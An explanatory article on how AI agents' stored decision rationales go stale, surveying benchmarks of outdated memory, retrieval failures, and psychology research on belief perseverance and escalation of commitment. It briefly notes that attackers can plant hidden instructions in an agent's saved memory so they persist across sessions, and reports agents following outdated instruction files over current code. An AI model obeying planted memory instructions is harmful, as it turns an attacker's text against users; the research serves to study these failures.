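# Outdated Reasons in Agent Memory: How Recorded Decisions Outlive Their Premises

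## What is a stored rationale, and how does it go out of date?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by reading text, calling tools such as a code editor or a database, and using the results to choose its next step. Some agents now work on one project for weeks or months, which produces more history than a model can take in at once. The agent therefore saves notes for later sessions to continue from, including what it or its users decided and why. If the facts behind a decision change but the note does not, the agent may keep following or defending the old choice for reasons that no longer hold.

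### How an agent remembers

A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it knows, usually stay the same from one session to the next, and only the text it is given changes. Agent memory here means text or data that an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) write that agents "remember by writing". They compare this to keeping a diary, where a written lesson helps only if the owner opens the diary at the right moment, while a lesson the owner has absorbed is always available.

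Within a session, the model works from its context window, the text it can read at one time. The window's size is limited and measured in tokens (roughly, word fragments), and models recall its contents less reliably as it fills. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a research agent that has to read eight review documents of about 40,000 tokens each, more than a 200,000-token window can hold. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. A good summary keeps decisions and open questions but always loses some detail. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has 50 exchanges a day. After a week, its history has been summarised at least three times. A rare instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly,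 may have been kept in the first summary but lost by the third.

A file is the simplest tool for keeping information beyond a session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for its coding agent, Claude Code, which are instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. The agent loads the main instruction files at the start of every session, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes. Anthropic suggests putting architectural decisions in the instruction files and advises users to review those files periodically and remove anything outdated. The agent loads the files whether or not users have done this.

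Larger collections need a search step, called retrieval. The usual method converts each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then fetches the notes closest in meaning to the current task. This similarity doesn't indicate whether a note is still true. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign, because it can remain highly relevant to the query.

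Some systems rewrite their memory from time to time, a process called consolidation. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced by the latest value. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a similar process for ChatGPT. Its example is a user who mentions being in Singapore, goes home, and later still gets takeaway suggestions for Singapore. Keeping track of dates would largely fix that error. Other changes are harder to catch, because a job that works from old notes and sessions has little evidence of a new fact that never came up in a session.

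### What a stored rationale contains

Consider a coding agent that looks after a web application. The application has background jobs, such as sending receipts, which wait in a queue until a worker process picks them up. The queue could sit in PostgreSQL, the database that the application already uses, or in Redis, a separate in-memory store that suits fast queues but is one more system for somebody to run. The agent saves this record:

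> Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL, not Redis. Load is under 50 jobs a second, and the operations team does not run Redis.

The first sentence states the decision. The second gives the rationale, which is the recorded reasons for the decision. The rationale rests on two premises, facts that must hold for it to support the decision. Eight months later, both premises are false because the load is well above 50 jobs a second and the operations team runs Redis.

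The recorded reason no longer supports choosing PostgreSQL, so the question is open again. PostgreSQL may still be the right choice, because it may handle the new load well and moving a working queue has its own drawbacks.

The record also leaves out how the two premises fit together. If low load was reason enough, the arrival of Redis changes nothing while the load stays low. If the decision needed both premises, losing either one reopens it. How much an agent has to redo therefore depends on how the premises combine. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a simulated supply-chain assistant whose stored conclusions rested on several facts at once, under rules such as "A or B" and "at least two of these four". With one of their two models, they counted 2,630 cases in which a stored conclusion depended on a corrected fact. The conclusion had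 become wrong in only 682 of them, because in the rest the remaining facts still supported it.

A record must contain enough information for someone to reconsider the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of "selected tool A", which records the outcome but omits the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time. Asking a model for a rationale afterwards doesn't solve this, because its answer may not match the actual reasons for the choice. Researchers on software design have long argued for recording such reasoning in a structured form. One notation, which *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) adopts for coding agents, lists the question, the options and the criteria for judging them. Many software teams use architecture decision records, short documents that each describe one decision with its context, status and consequences.

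Agents store reasons partly to avoid repeating work. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Stored reasons also help keep a long task consistent, so that Thursday's code follows the plan that Tuesday's code assumed. Finally, they keep settled questions from being reopened. A new session can see from the code that the queue is in PostgreSQL, but without the recorded reason it could easily take that for an oversight and propose Redis. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) rates the decision record as the most valuable file in a repository for agentic work because neither code nor tests can show the reasoning that led from a goal to a particular implementation.

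Leaving out the reasons would not make old decisions go away, either. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied a coding agent after compaction had removed the reasoning in which it chose an approach. The agent continued in the same direction in 40 of 70 runs. Its context still contained the later text and tool calls, which it had produced on the assumption that the approach would work. Such a decision is harder to review than the PostgreSQL record because it has no recorded premise to check.

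### Stale, mistaken and planted memories

The PostgreSQL record was true on the day the agent saved it. A memory is stale when it was true or justified when it was written and no longer is. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that repays a friend through the payment app Venmo. The assistant looks up the friend's phone number, finds the account, sends the money and saves the account for next time. Then the number passes to somebody else. On the next request, the assistant finds the saved account, skips the look-up and pays a stranger. The model made nothing up, and the memory search returned the best match for the request.

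Other memories are wrong from the start. After a few failures, an agent may conclude that an interface always returns errors with a certain setting, and record this. Du worries that the agent will then avoid that call and never collect the evidence that would correct the note. Attackers can also plant memories. Xu and colleagues warn that if an agent automatically saves text from web pages or documents, an attacker's hidden instruction that would have lasted one session can keep working in later ones.

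The remedies differ. Ren and Zhang's own memory system includes a check that a stored answer follows from the facts saved alongside it, and this catches planted notes that contradict their own evidence. The PostgreSQL record would pass such a check without difficulty, since low load and no Redis do support PostgreSQL. Only a look at today's load reveals the problem. (Usage varies here. Chae and colleagues call a stored conclusion stale whenever it disagrees with the corrected facts, even if the model got it wrong at the outset.)

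*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) treats staleness as a relation between a memory and the current record. Suppose the PostgreSQL note links to the load measurement it came from. Such a link from a memory to its source is called provenance. When a newer measurement replaces the old one, which is called supersession, the link remains correct because the note did come from the old measurement.

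A stale record therefore remains accurate about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of someone who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney address should no longer influence restaurant suggestions, but it is still the right answer when someone asks where the person used to live. Likewise, a new developer who asks why the queue is in PostgreSQL needs the old note.

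### Four ways a premise fails

When a premise stops being true, the amount of evidence that reaches the agent varies. The easiest case is an explicit correction, such as a developer writing, "Operations runs Redis now, so that note is out of date." The agent still has to find the note and deal with anything that depended on it, but it doesn't have to infer that the premise changed.

In an implied change, new information conflicts with an old belief without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise outdated memories, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the queue example, a developer might ask for an alert when the operations team's Redis servers run low on memory. The request doesn't mention the queue, but it makes little sense unless the team runs Redis.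 An agent can also read too much into such remarks. *TRACE* (2026), a method for checking the memories of agents that work together, does not treat a memory as outdated just because new information shares its topic. A conversation about train travel doesn't change an existing itinerary, while a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. By the same standard, a question about how Redis works is not evidence that anybody has installed it.

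Sometimes a premise goes out of date because another fact it depends on changes. Chao and colleagues' example is a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. In the queue example, the agent might learn that the company has signed a very large customer. More users will create more jobs and make the premise about load false, but the record doesn't link customers to jobs. The agent has to supply that link from its general knowledge, probably while it is busy with something else.

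Finally, a premise can become false without anyone telling the agent. For example, the load may rise week by week on a monitoring dashboard, but no one mentions it in a session. Ren and Zhang argue that most methods for maintaining agent memory wait for a trigger, such as a new document, a version number or a correction from the user. Without one, no update starts. Checking the memory for contradictions doesn't help either, because the new fact was never recorded there. The agent can find out only by querying the live system, and each query takes time and money. A wrong guess may do more harm, particularly if the agent uses it to send a payment rather than just answer a question.

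One premise can go through several of these. The operations team might install Redis in March without telling the agent. The note would then be silently stale until June, when the request for a memory alert implies that Redis has been installed.

### Four steps at which revision can break down

For a change in the world to alter what the agent does, the agent has to notice that something may have changed, look up the source of its memory, trace what else depended on it, and act on the result.

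An agent fails to notice that a stored fact is out of date when it assumes the fact is current simply because it is stored. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives the example of a user's "usual airline". If the user has switched airlines but the memory still lists the old one, an agent that acts on the memory will use the wrong airline, even when the correct information is already in its context.

An agent that doubts its memory still has to check the right record. Nakayashiki gave models six inherited memories and let them inspect the sources of two. One memory stated a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn, and the models looked up its source in only about one episode in five. In the main run, their decision followed the newer record in all 32 cases where they chose that source themselves and so saw the record, but in only 2 of the 118 where they did not. A look-up can also return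 nothing. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory design for coding agents whose outside dependencies change, allows three verdicts on an earlier claim: unaffected, affected and unprovable. For an agent that cannot open the load dashboard, the verdict is unprovable, and it should treat the premise as unknown.

The next step is to trace the later decisions that depend on the outdated one. Perhaps the agent also capped the number of bulk emails to spare PostgreSQL, and wrote a nightly job to clean up the queue table. Correcting the load figure leaves both in place. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, models answered 90.7% of test questions correctly when the source fact was corrected but an outdated conclusion drawn from it stayed in memory, and 99.6% once the conclusion was removed. Tracing can also catch too much. Wang and colleagues' tests include a memory that closely resembles the outdated one but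 does not depend on it, and a system that retires notes by resemblance would discard it.

Agents also fail at the last step. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where the up-to-date fact is in the agent's context but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version. Better retrieval cannot fix this, because the agent already has the fact. Chao and colleagues report the same gap between finding new evidence and acting on it. Their result differs from Nakayashiki's 32 out of 32, most likely because of how the evidence was presented. Nakayashiki's archive returned the newer record directly beneath the old one, with a status line, while Chao and colleagues placed an unmarked hint somewhere in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. Agents at work probably encounter unmarked evidence more often. The coding agent may well read the load graph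 in the morning while fixing an unrelated bug, then build a new feature on the PostgreSQL queue in the afternoon, giving the old note as its reason.

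## How often do agents act on outdated memories?

In tests, agents act on outdated memories anywhere from almost never to almost always. The same model can do well or badly depending on how the user words the request and whether the model can still see the old statement. Nobody has published a rate for agents in real use. Researchers have measured only how often an agent goes wrong when an outdated memory is already present.

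### Recognising a change and acting on it

Several later studies reuse STALE, a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Chao and colleagues released in May 2026. For each scenario, a language model wrote a pair of remarks in which the later one implicitly makes the earlier one out of date, and human experts reviewed and edited the pair. Each pair appears in a long chat history among unrelated conversations. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as with the move from Seattle to Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact makes another out of date through an unstated link, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

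Each scenario comes with three prompts. A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. A loaded request assumes the belief is true, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. An open request asks for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning either remark. A second model marked the answers, and its marks matched human marks 95.8% of the time.

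| Percent correct, May 2026 (same fact / linked fact) | Direct question | Loaded request | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| LightMem (memory system, with GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models. On same-fact changes, it recognised the outdated belief in 92% of cases when asked directly, but corrected it in only 30% when a request assumed it. The history was identical both times, so the model had the evidence and could interpret it, but usually didn't check the belief when the user seemed to share it.

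This matters for stored rationales because most requests to a working agent are loaded or open. For example, a developer might write, "Since load is so low, just run the queue clean-up once a night." The developer is asking for a clean-up job and hasn't asked the agent to check the load.

Some of the low scores probably reflect strict marking. An answer had to show awareness of the change, so a sound maintenance plan that didn't mention the broken leg would fail. A few of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on a long trip to Arizona could tell the same story.

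Later scores are higher, but hard to compare with earlier ones. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (November 2026) ran all 400 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna. The model answered 69.8% of the questions correctly with the whole history in its context, and between 36.4% and 56.5% with each of four memory systems in place of the full history. Goel and colleagues used a different model to mark the answers, and they asked the three questions in one conversation, whereas Chao and colleagues asked each separately. A model that has just answered a direct question about cycling may be more likely to handle the loaded request correctly. Goel and colleagues also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. It's therefore unclear how much of the rise from 55.2% comes from better models.

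How a system handles its memory can matter more than which model it uses. In September 2026, *TRACE* reported results for several methods on the linked-fact scenarios, all using Gemini, and on one batch of 64 the results ranged from 8.3% to 91.2%.

The gap between recognising a change and acting on it has also persisted despite attempts to close it. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, revises old entries as new evidence arrives. It reached 91% on direct questions about same-fact changes but only 32% on open requests. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (August 2026) offers an explanation. Answers to open requests often leave the outdated assumption unstated. For example, a commuting plan full of cycle routes depends on the user being able to ride, but doesn't state this. A check that searches the draft for outdated statements will therefore find nothing to correct.

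Newer models behave similarly when memories conflict and nothing settles which is right. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (August 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were better at describing the conflict than at asking the user a question whose answer would have changed the recommendation.

### Retrieved but not used

A wrong answer could mean that the search missed the new evidence. To check this, Chao and colleagues analyzed the failures of LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested.

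LightMem's failures began when it stored the new remark. It found the related old entry among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory with equal status. For direct questions, the new evidence was among the top 20 results 77.5% of the time, but the old evidence ranked first 88.2% of the time. Retrieval was similar for loaded requests, and the system failed on 99.0% of those for which it had retrieved the new evidence.

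Ranking doesn't explain all the failures. For open requests, which don't mention the old belief, the old evidence ranked first only 25.5% of the time, but the system still failed in 78.6% of the cases where the new evidence was available. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, wrote these answers, and a stronger model would probably make better use of the same results.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for a related failure, in which an agent goes along with what a user once said or preferred even though current evidence or the task calls for something else. Three of its five tasks test whether an agent can keep a memory from settling a factual question, from being applied outside the situation it belongs to, and from overriding verified evidence. Another tests whether the agent picks the current preference after the user has changed it, and the last tests whether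 it still uses valid preferences when it should.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated version of a changed preference in 16.3% of cases when it could read the full conversation. When it used one of seven memory systems instead, it did so in 22.0% to 48.6% of cases, depending on the system. The smaller Qwen3-8B relied on the outdated preference in 56.2% of cases with the full conversation, and the memory systems lowered or raised that rate by up to 14 percentage points.

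Across three of the systems, 61–62% of all errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. That fits the LightMem diagnosis, but when Xiang and colleagues analysed STALE and three other benchmarks, they found that most errors occurred when the retrieved text didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. The two teams may have counted differently, since finding the new remark somewhere in 20 results is a weaker condition than finding all the evidence an answer needs. Either way, better search would fix some of the errors but leave many others.

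Xiang and colleagues got mixed results from telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full conversation in view, the instruction raised the model's score on conflicts between memory and evidence by 31.6 points. But it lowered the score by 13 to 21 points on the task that required using valid preferences, because the model also used good memories less. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered scores by an average of 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system, seemingly because the model defended or abandoned its answers without looking at the memory again.

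*EvalMem* (September 2026) compared seven memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and on another benchmark built around changing states. All seven did worse on the changing states, by 7.3 points on average. The hardest questions involved rollbacks, where a change is later undone, and 47.3% of those answers were correct. In the queue example, a rollback would be the operations team installing Redis and then removing it.

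### An old statement next to a new one

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the harm an obsolete fact does when an agent also has the current one. For each of 74 questions, the model received four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. In one version, the current statement appeared with three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement took the place of one of the unrelated ones. The model, the instruction and the number of statements stayed the same.

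Qwen2.5-7B answered 100% of the questions correctly in the first version and 44.6% in the second. The larger Qwen3-14B went from 100% to 87.8%. Together, the models made 50 errors in the second version, giving the obsolete value each time.

An important weakness of the design, which Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge, is that the benchmark's invented updates often contradict real-world knowledge. For example, an early statement credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, its real author, and a later one credits it to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. The swap shows that these old statements do harm, but some of that harm comes from their familiarity.

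Giving the model more text didn't help either. In a separate test on 100 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved evidence from 64 tokens to 512. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the evidence always included the newest statement.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) used real changes drawn from the public database Wikidata, such as athletes changing teams and politicians changing parties. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the 468 test questions. This is about what one would expect, since old and new statements about an athlete's team, for example, name the same person and match a question about the current team equally well.

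Murshed then compared two memory stores, one that had overwritten old versions of statements and one that still listed them lower in the search results. Both stores returned the same top result for each question. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the overwritten store and 32.7% with the one that kept old versions. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. A developer who checked only the top result would have missed this difference.

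Most of this harm disappeared when Murshed showed the year next to each statement. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with either store, and GLM-4.6's gap shrank to 1.5 points. This looks better than the result of the swap experiment, where numbering the statements wasn't enough, but the two experiments used different models and different facts. Qwen2.5-14B could answer only 8.8% of Murshed's questions from its own knowledge, so that knowledge was unlikely to bias it toward the old answer.

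Some systems record that a statement is outdated but don't use that information when they search. In a test on 150 facts, the memory product Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced statements as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks and returned the current statement first 34.7% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid statements first, the figure rose to 83.3%.

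### Misleading dates

Dates help only if they are right. *The Memory Trust Gap* (September 2026) tested this on four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, the prompt includes a calendar entry listing a meeting in Room B and a stored note listing it in Room A. Without the note, every model chose the right room at least 98% of the time.

A plain outdated note misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the other three almost never. The experimenters then made the note look more trustworthy in stages, partly by giving it a later date. At the final stage, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. A separate experiment varied the note's label, date, source and position independently. Dating the note later than the calendar entry, even by a single day, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's reliance on it by 56 percentage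 points and the smallest model's by 26. The larger models seem to have been vulnerable because they could read the dates correctly.

Preferring the newer of two records is usually sensible, but a memory system could easily create misleading dates by accident. For example, if a consolidation job tidied up the eight-month-old PostgreSQL note and stamped it with today's date, the note would look newer than last week's load measurement. A model that prefers newer records would then use the outdated note instead of the measurement.

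Adding information about each record's status helped all four models, especially the two larger ones. Settling the conflict before the model read anything worked best, with near-perfect accuracy at every size, but some other part of the system then has to identify which record is current. All four models are small, and much larger ones may weigh a date against a source differently.

A second set of scenarios gave the models only the outdated note, with no current evidence, and they followed it 92–100% of the time. The prompt gave them nothing better to go on, so the high rate counts less against them.

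### When stale memory is worse than none

In *When Memory Lies* (August 2026), Sun and Zhang tested whether an agent might be better off remembering nothing. Their agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of ice, where some squares are holes that end the game. It carries 64 notes, one for each square, such as a note that a square is safe to walk on. Before the game starts, some of the ice melts and some holes freeze, which makes about 14% of the notes wrong. The agent sees the whole current grid as text at every step.

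| Games ending in a hole, 250 per cell | No memory | All notes | Suspect notes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with its outdated notes as with none. It died after 8.5 steps on average, while a successful crossing took 14.5. These early deaths suggest it was following a remembered route into new holes rather than getting lost.

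GPT-4o could find the bad notes when it had no other task. For the results in the last column, Sun and Zhang had each model compare its notes with the current grid in batches of ten, then deleted the ones it flagged. This reduced GPT-4o's deaths almost to the level without memory. As in STALE, the model could recognise an outdated belief but didn't do so unprompted while working on another task.

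Notes are unusually unhelpful in the grid, however, because the agent can see every square, so a note can only repeat or contradict what is in view. The coding agent can't see the queue's load without querying a dashboard, and an old figure may be better than none. The experiment therefore supports checking notes against whatever the agent can already see, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an agent should keep notes at all.

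### Why there is no rate for agents at work

To turn test scores into a rate, one would need to know how often a harmful outdated memory reaches an agent in the first place. *Fortunate Recall* (September 2026) puts the relationship into a formula:

share of tasks passed = (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*

Here *s* is the share of tasks in which the retrieved text includes a harmful outdated memory, *a* is the pass rate without one, and *b* is the pass rate with one. In its tests, *a* was 75.8% and *b* was 6.0%. The memory system Mem0 had an *s* of 27%, which gives an overall pass rate of about 57%. A system with an *s* of 8% would pass about 70%. (Tasks that attract outdated memories may be harder anyway, so the memories need not be responsible for the whole gap between *a* and *b*.)

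STALE fixes *s* at 100% from the user's side because every scenario contains a change. An agent that distrusted everything it remembered could score rather well on STALE and still be useless in practice. The value of *s* for deployed agents is unknown, though it surely varies with the project, the age of the notes and the task.

Even within one project, how often agents act on outdated memories depends heavily on the task. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (November 2026) gave coding agents an instruction file that named an outdated folder. Claude Haiku went to that folder in all 20 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 4 of 20 when the report named the faulty function. Recent models also follow outdated files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and found that only 4.2% of the agents' choices followed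 the current code when an outdated file contradicted it.

Most of these tests also use memories of facts and preferences, such as where somebody lives or which team an athlete rides for, rather than decisions. When such a fact changes, a new value replaces the old one, and the marker can check for it. A recorded decision has no automatic replacement when circumstances change. If the load on the queue rises, one agent might reconsider PostgreSQL and keep it, while another keeps it only because the choice is in its notes. A test that marks only the answer couldn't distinguish between them. These experiments also don't compare a bare decision with the same decision plus its reasons, so they can't show whether the reasons make an agent more or less willing to change the decision.

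The scenarios are also mostly artificial. Even Murshed, who uses real facts, presents them to the model as short sentences written from templates. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to field evidence. It examined 100 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents. Peng and colleagues looked for cases where an agent relied on earlier information despite evidence that it no longer applied, and where something visibly went wrong afterwards, such as a failed task, a correction from the user or an unsafe change. A model proposed 60 such cases, and the researchers kept 40 after checking the cited turns and their order.

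The 40 are candidates rather than confirmed failures, and one session could contain more than one, so this isn't a 40% failure rate. The search could also find only cases where the session itself contained both contradictory evidence and a visible consequence. It would miss an agent that keeps building on the old PostgreSQL note if nobody mentions the load during the session.

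## Does writing down a reason make a decision harder to drop?

Recording a reason could make a decision either harder or easier to drop. An agent that reads "Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL" with two sensible reasons attached may treat the question as closed and use those reasons to defend the choice if anyone challenges it. But the reasons could also make the decision easier to revise by showing the agent what to check, in this case the load and whether anyone runs Redis. The instruction alone doesn't show which facts would change the answer.

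Psychologists tested something close to the entrenchment idea decades ago. Newer experiments on language models are relevant to both ideas, although they weren't designed to settle this question.

### People who lose the evidence and keep the belief

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, then later admitted that they had assigned the results at random. Participants accepted this explanation, but those given "good" results still rated their own ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given "bad" ones. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the session and overheard the admission showed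 the same effect, which psychologists call belief perseverance.

Ross and colleagues found that participants' mistaken self-assessments generally disappeared when the experimenters also described belief perseverance and how it might affect the participants. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) conclude from this and other early studies that a standard debriefing generally fails to undo a false belief completely.

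These participants didn't have to explain anything. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) added a written explanation. In the second of its two experiments, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw how each had answered a test of willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half. A third of the students then wrote an explanation of the link they had seen between risk-taking and success, and learned straight afterwards that the experimenters had invented both firefighters. Another third learned this without writing anything, and the rest neither wrote an explanation nor learned the truth.

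All the students then gave their own opinions. Among other things, they estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters' answers to some new test items would be risky. The table shows the average difference (good minus bad), so a positive number means students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

| Expected difference in risky answers (points) | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious one succeeded | Gap |
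|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the truth, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Learned the truth, wrote an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned the truth, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Among students who had written an explanation, the gap was 84% as large as among those who never learned the truth, compared with 45% for students who had written nothing. They believed the debriefing and could describe it accurately, but they thought it had little to do with what firefighters are really like. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

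Each cell of the table represents ten students. On a more direct question about successful and failed firefighters, explaining had an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant by itself. The students who wrote explanations ended up further from the belief they should have held, but writing may have strengthened that belief from the start rather than protected it after they learned the truth. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth.

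Anderson and colleagues propose that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has pictured a brave firefighter rescuing people while a timid one stands by has a reason to believe that brave people make better firefighters, and that reason doesn't depend on the two invented cases. In their first experiment, which offers some support, beliefs survived better among students who wrote a general explanation of this kind than among those who only restated how the two firefighters had answered. The correlation was weaker and not significant in the second experiment, though it held when the researchers combined the two.

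If this carries over to agents, the kind of reason matters. "Load is under 50 jobs a second" is a measurement, and it no longer supports choosing PostgreSQL once the load has risen. "One system is simpler to run than two" is a general argument that would survive any change in load, and it might be a good one. Anderson and colleagues point out that persistence isn't always a mistake, because worthless evidence can still draw someone's attention to a real mechanism or to better evidence they already had. But their two groups held on to opposite beliefs about the same question with similar ease, so the fact that a plausible argument survives is weak evidence that it is right.

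The students also wrote their own explanations, a few minutes before the debriefing. An agent that opens a note in a later session only reads an explanation, which may have a weaker effect than writing one.

### Sticking with a failing choice

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, studied decisions instead of beliefs. Participants played a financial executive who puts research money into one of a company's two divisions, learns how that division has done, and then divides more money between the two. They were most likely to put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. This became known as escalation of commitment. The usual explanation is self-justification, meaning that people invest more hoping to prove they were right the first time.

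Later attempts to reproduce the experiment have had mixed success. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues found no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Self-justification is also in some doubt as a mechanism. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a replication of a different classic experiment, on people who act against their own opinions. Their opinions shifted whether or not they had a choice, although theory had predicted the shift for people who acted by choice.

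Responsibility matters here because an agent's later sessions mostly inherit decisions. *Vicarious entrapment*, a paper on escalation, cites several older experiments in which people escalated less when they weren't personally responsible for the first decision. A new session has much in common with a manager who takes over somebody else's project. On the other hand, its notes may tell it that it made the decision itself. (Organisations can also get stuck with old methods simply because practice has made them good at them, a "competency trap" that requires no self-justification at all.)

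### Defending a choice or trusting a note

An agent may keep an outdated decision because it trusts the note or because it defends the choice. In the first case, it reads that load is under 50 jobs a second, assumes this is current and builds on it, but would reconsider if it saw the dashboard. In the second, it sees 400 jobs a second on the dashboard but argues, for example, that the spike is temporary or that PostgreSQL only needs tuning, which it wouldn't find convincing if it were choosing for the first time.

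The finished code would look the same whether the cause was misplaced trust or defence of the decision. Giving the agent current information should correct misplaced trust, but it would help much less with defence, where the agent already has the information and explains it away.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would defend earlier decisions, using versions of Staw's task in 6,500 trials. When the model worked alone, they found almost no such defence. Its allocations followed the performance figures. After a good result, it gave the originally chosen division an average of just over $14 million out of $20 million, whether the model or a predecessor had made the choice. After a bad result, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had, so its own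 choice received, if anything, slightly less. When the model advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, it supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

Barkett and colleagues had two copies of a model exchange three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. They counted escalation in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals.

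That second figure should be treated with caution. The paper gives the average share of money that went to one of the divisions as 0.462 for the unequal pairs, 0.992 for the equal pairs and 0.487 overall, but two groups of nearly the same size with those averages would average about 0.73 overall. The two group averages have the same digits as the two escalation rates, which suggests an error somewhere in the table. Every pair also saw a bad result, so there is no way to tell whether equal pairs were sticking to the earlier choice or tended to agree on one division whatever had happened.

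In Barkett and colleagues' last study, a single model did spend heavily on a failing division. The prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed the division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and it gave at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

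In this study, the model hadn't made an earlier choice itself but had read that its character had. This is somewhat like agent memory, since a new session also has only text as a record of its past choices. But the text in the study included details that ordinary project notes rarely do, such as a divorce. The options also gave the character a financial interest in the failing division, and the prompt asked for a decision from a leader concerned with sunk costs and reputation, so the model may have been portraying such a person accurately. The study had no version that left out the history and kept everything else, so it can't show how much the history contributed.

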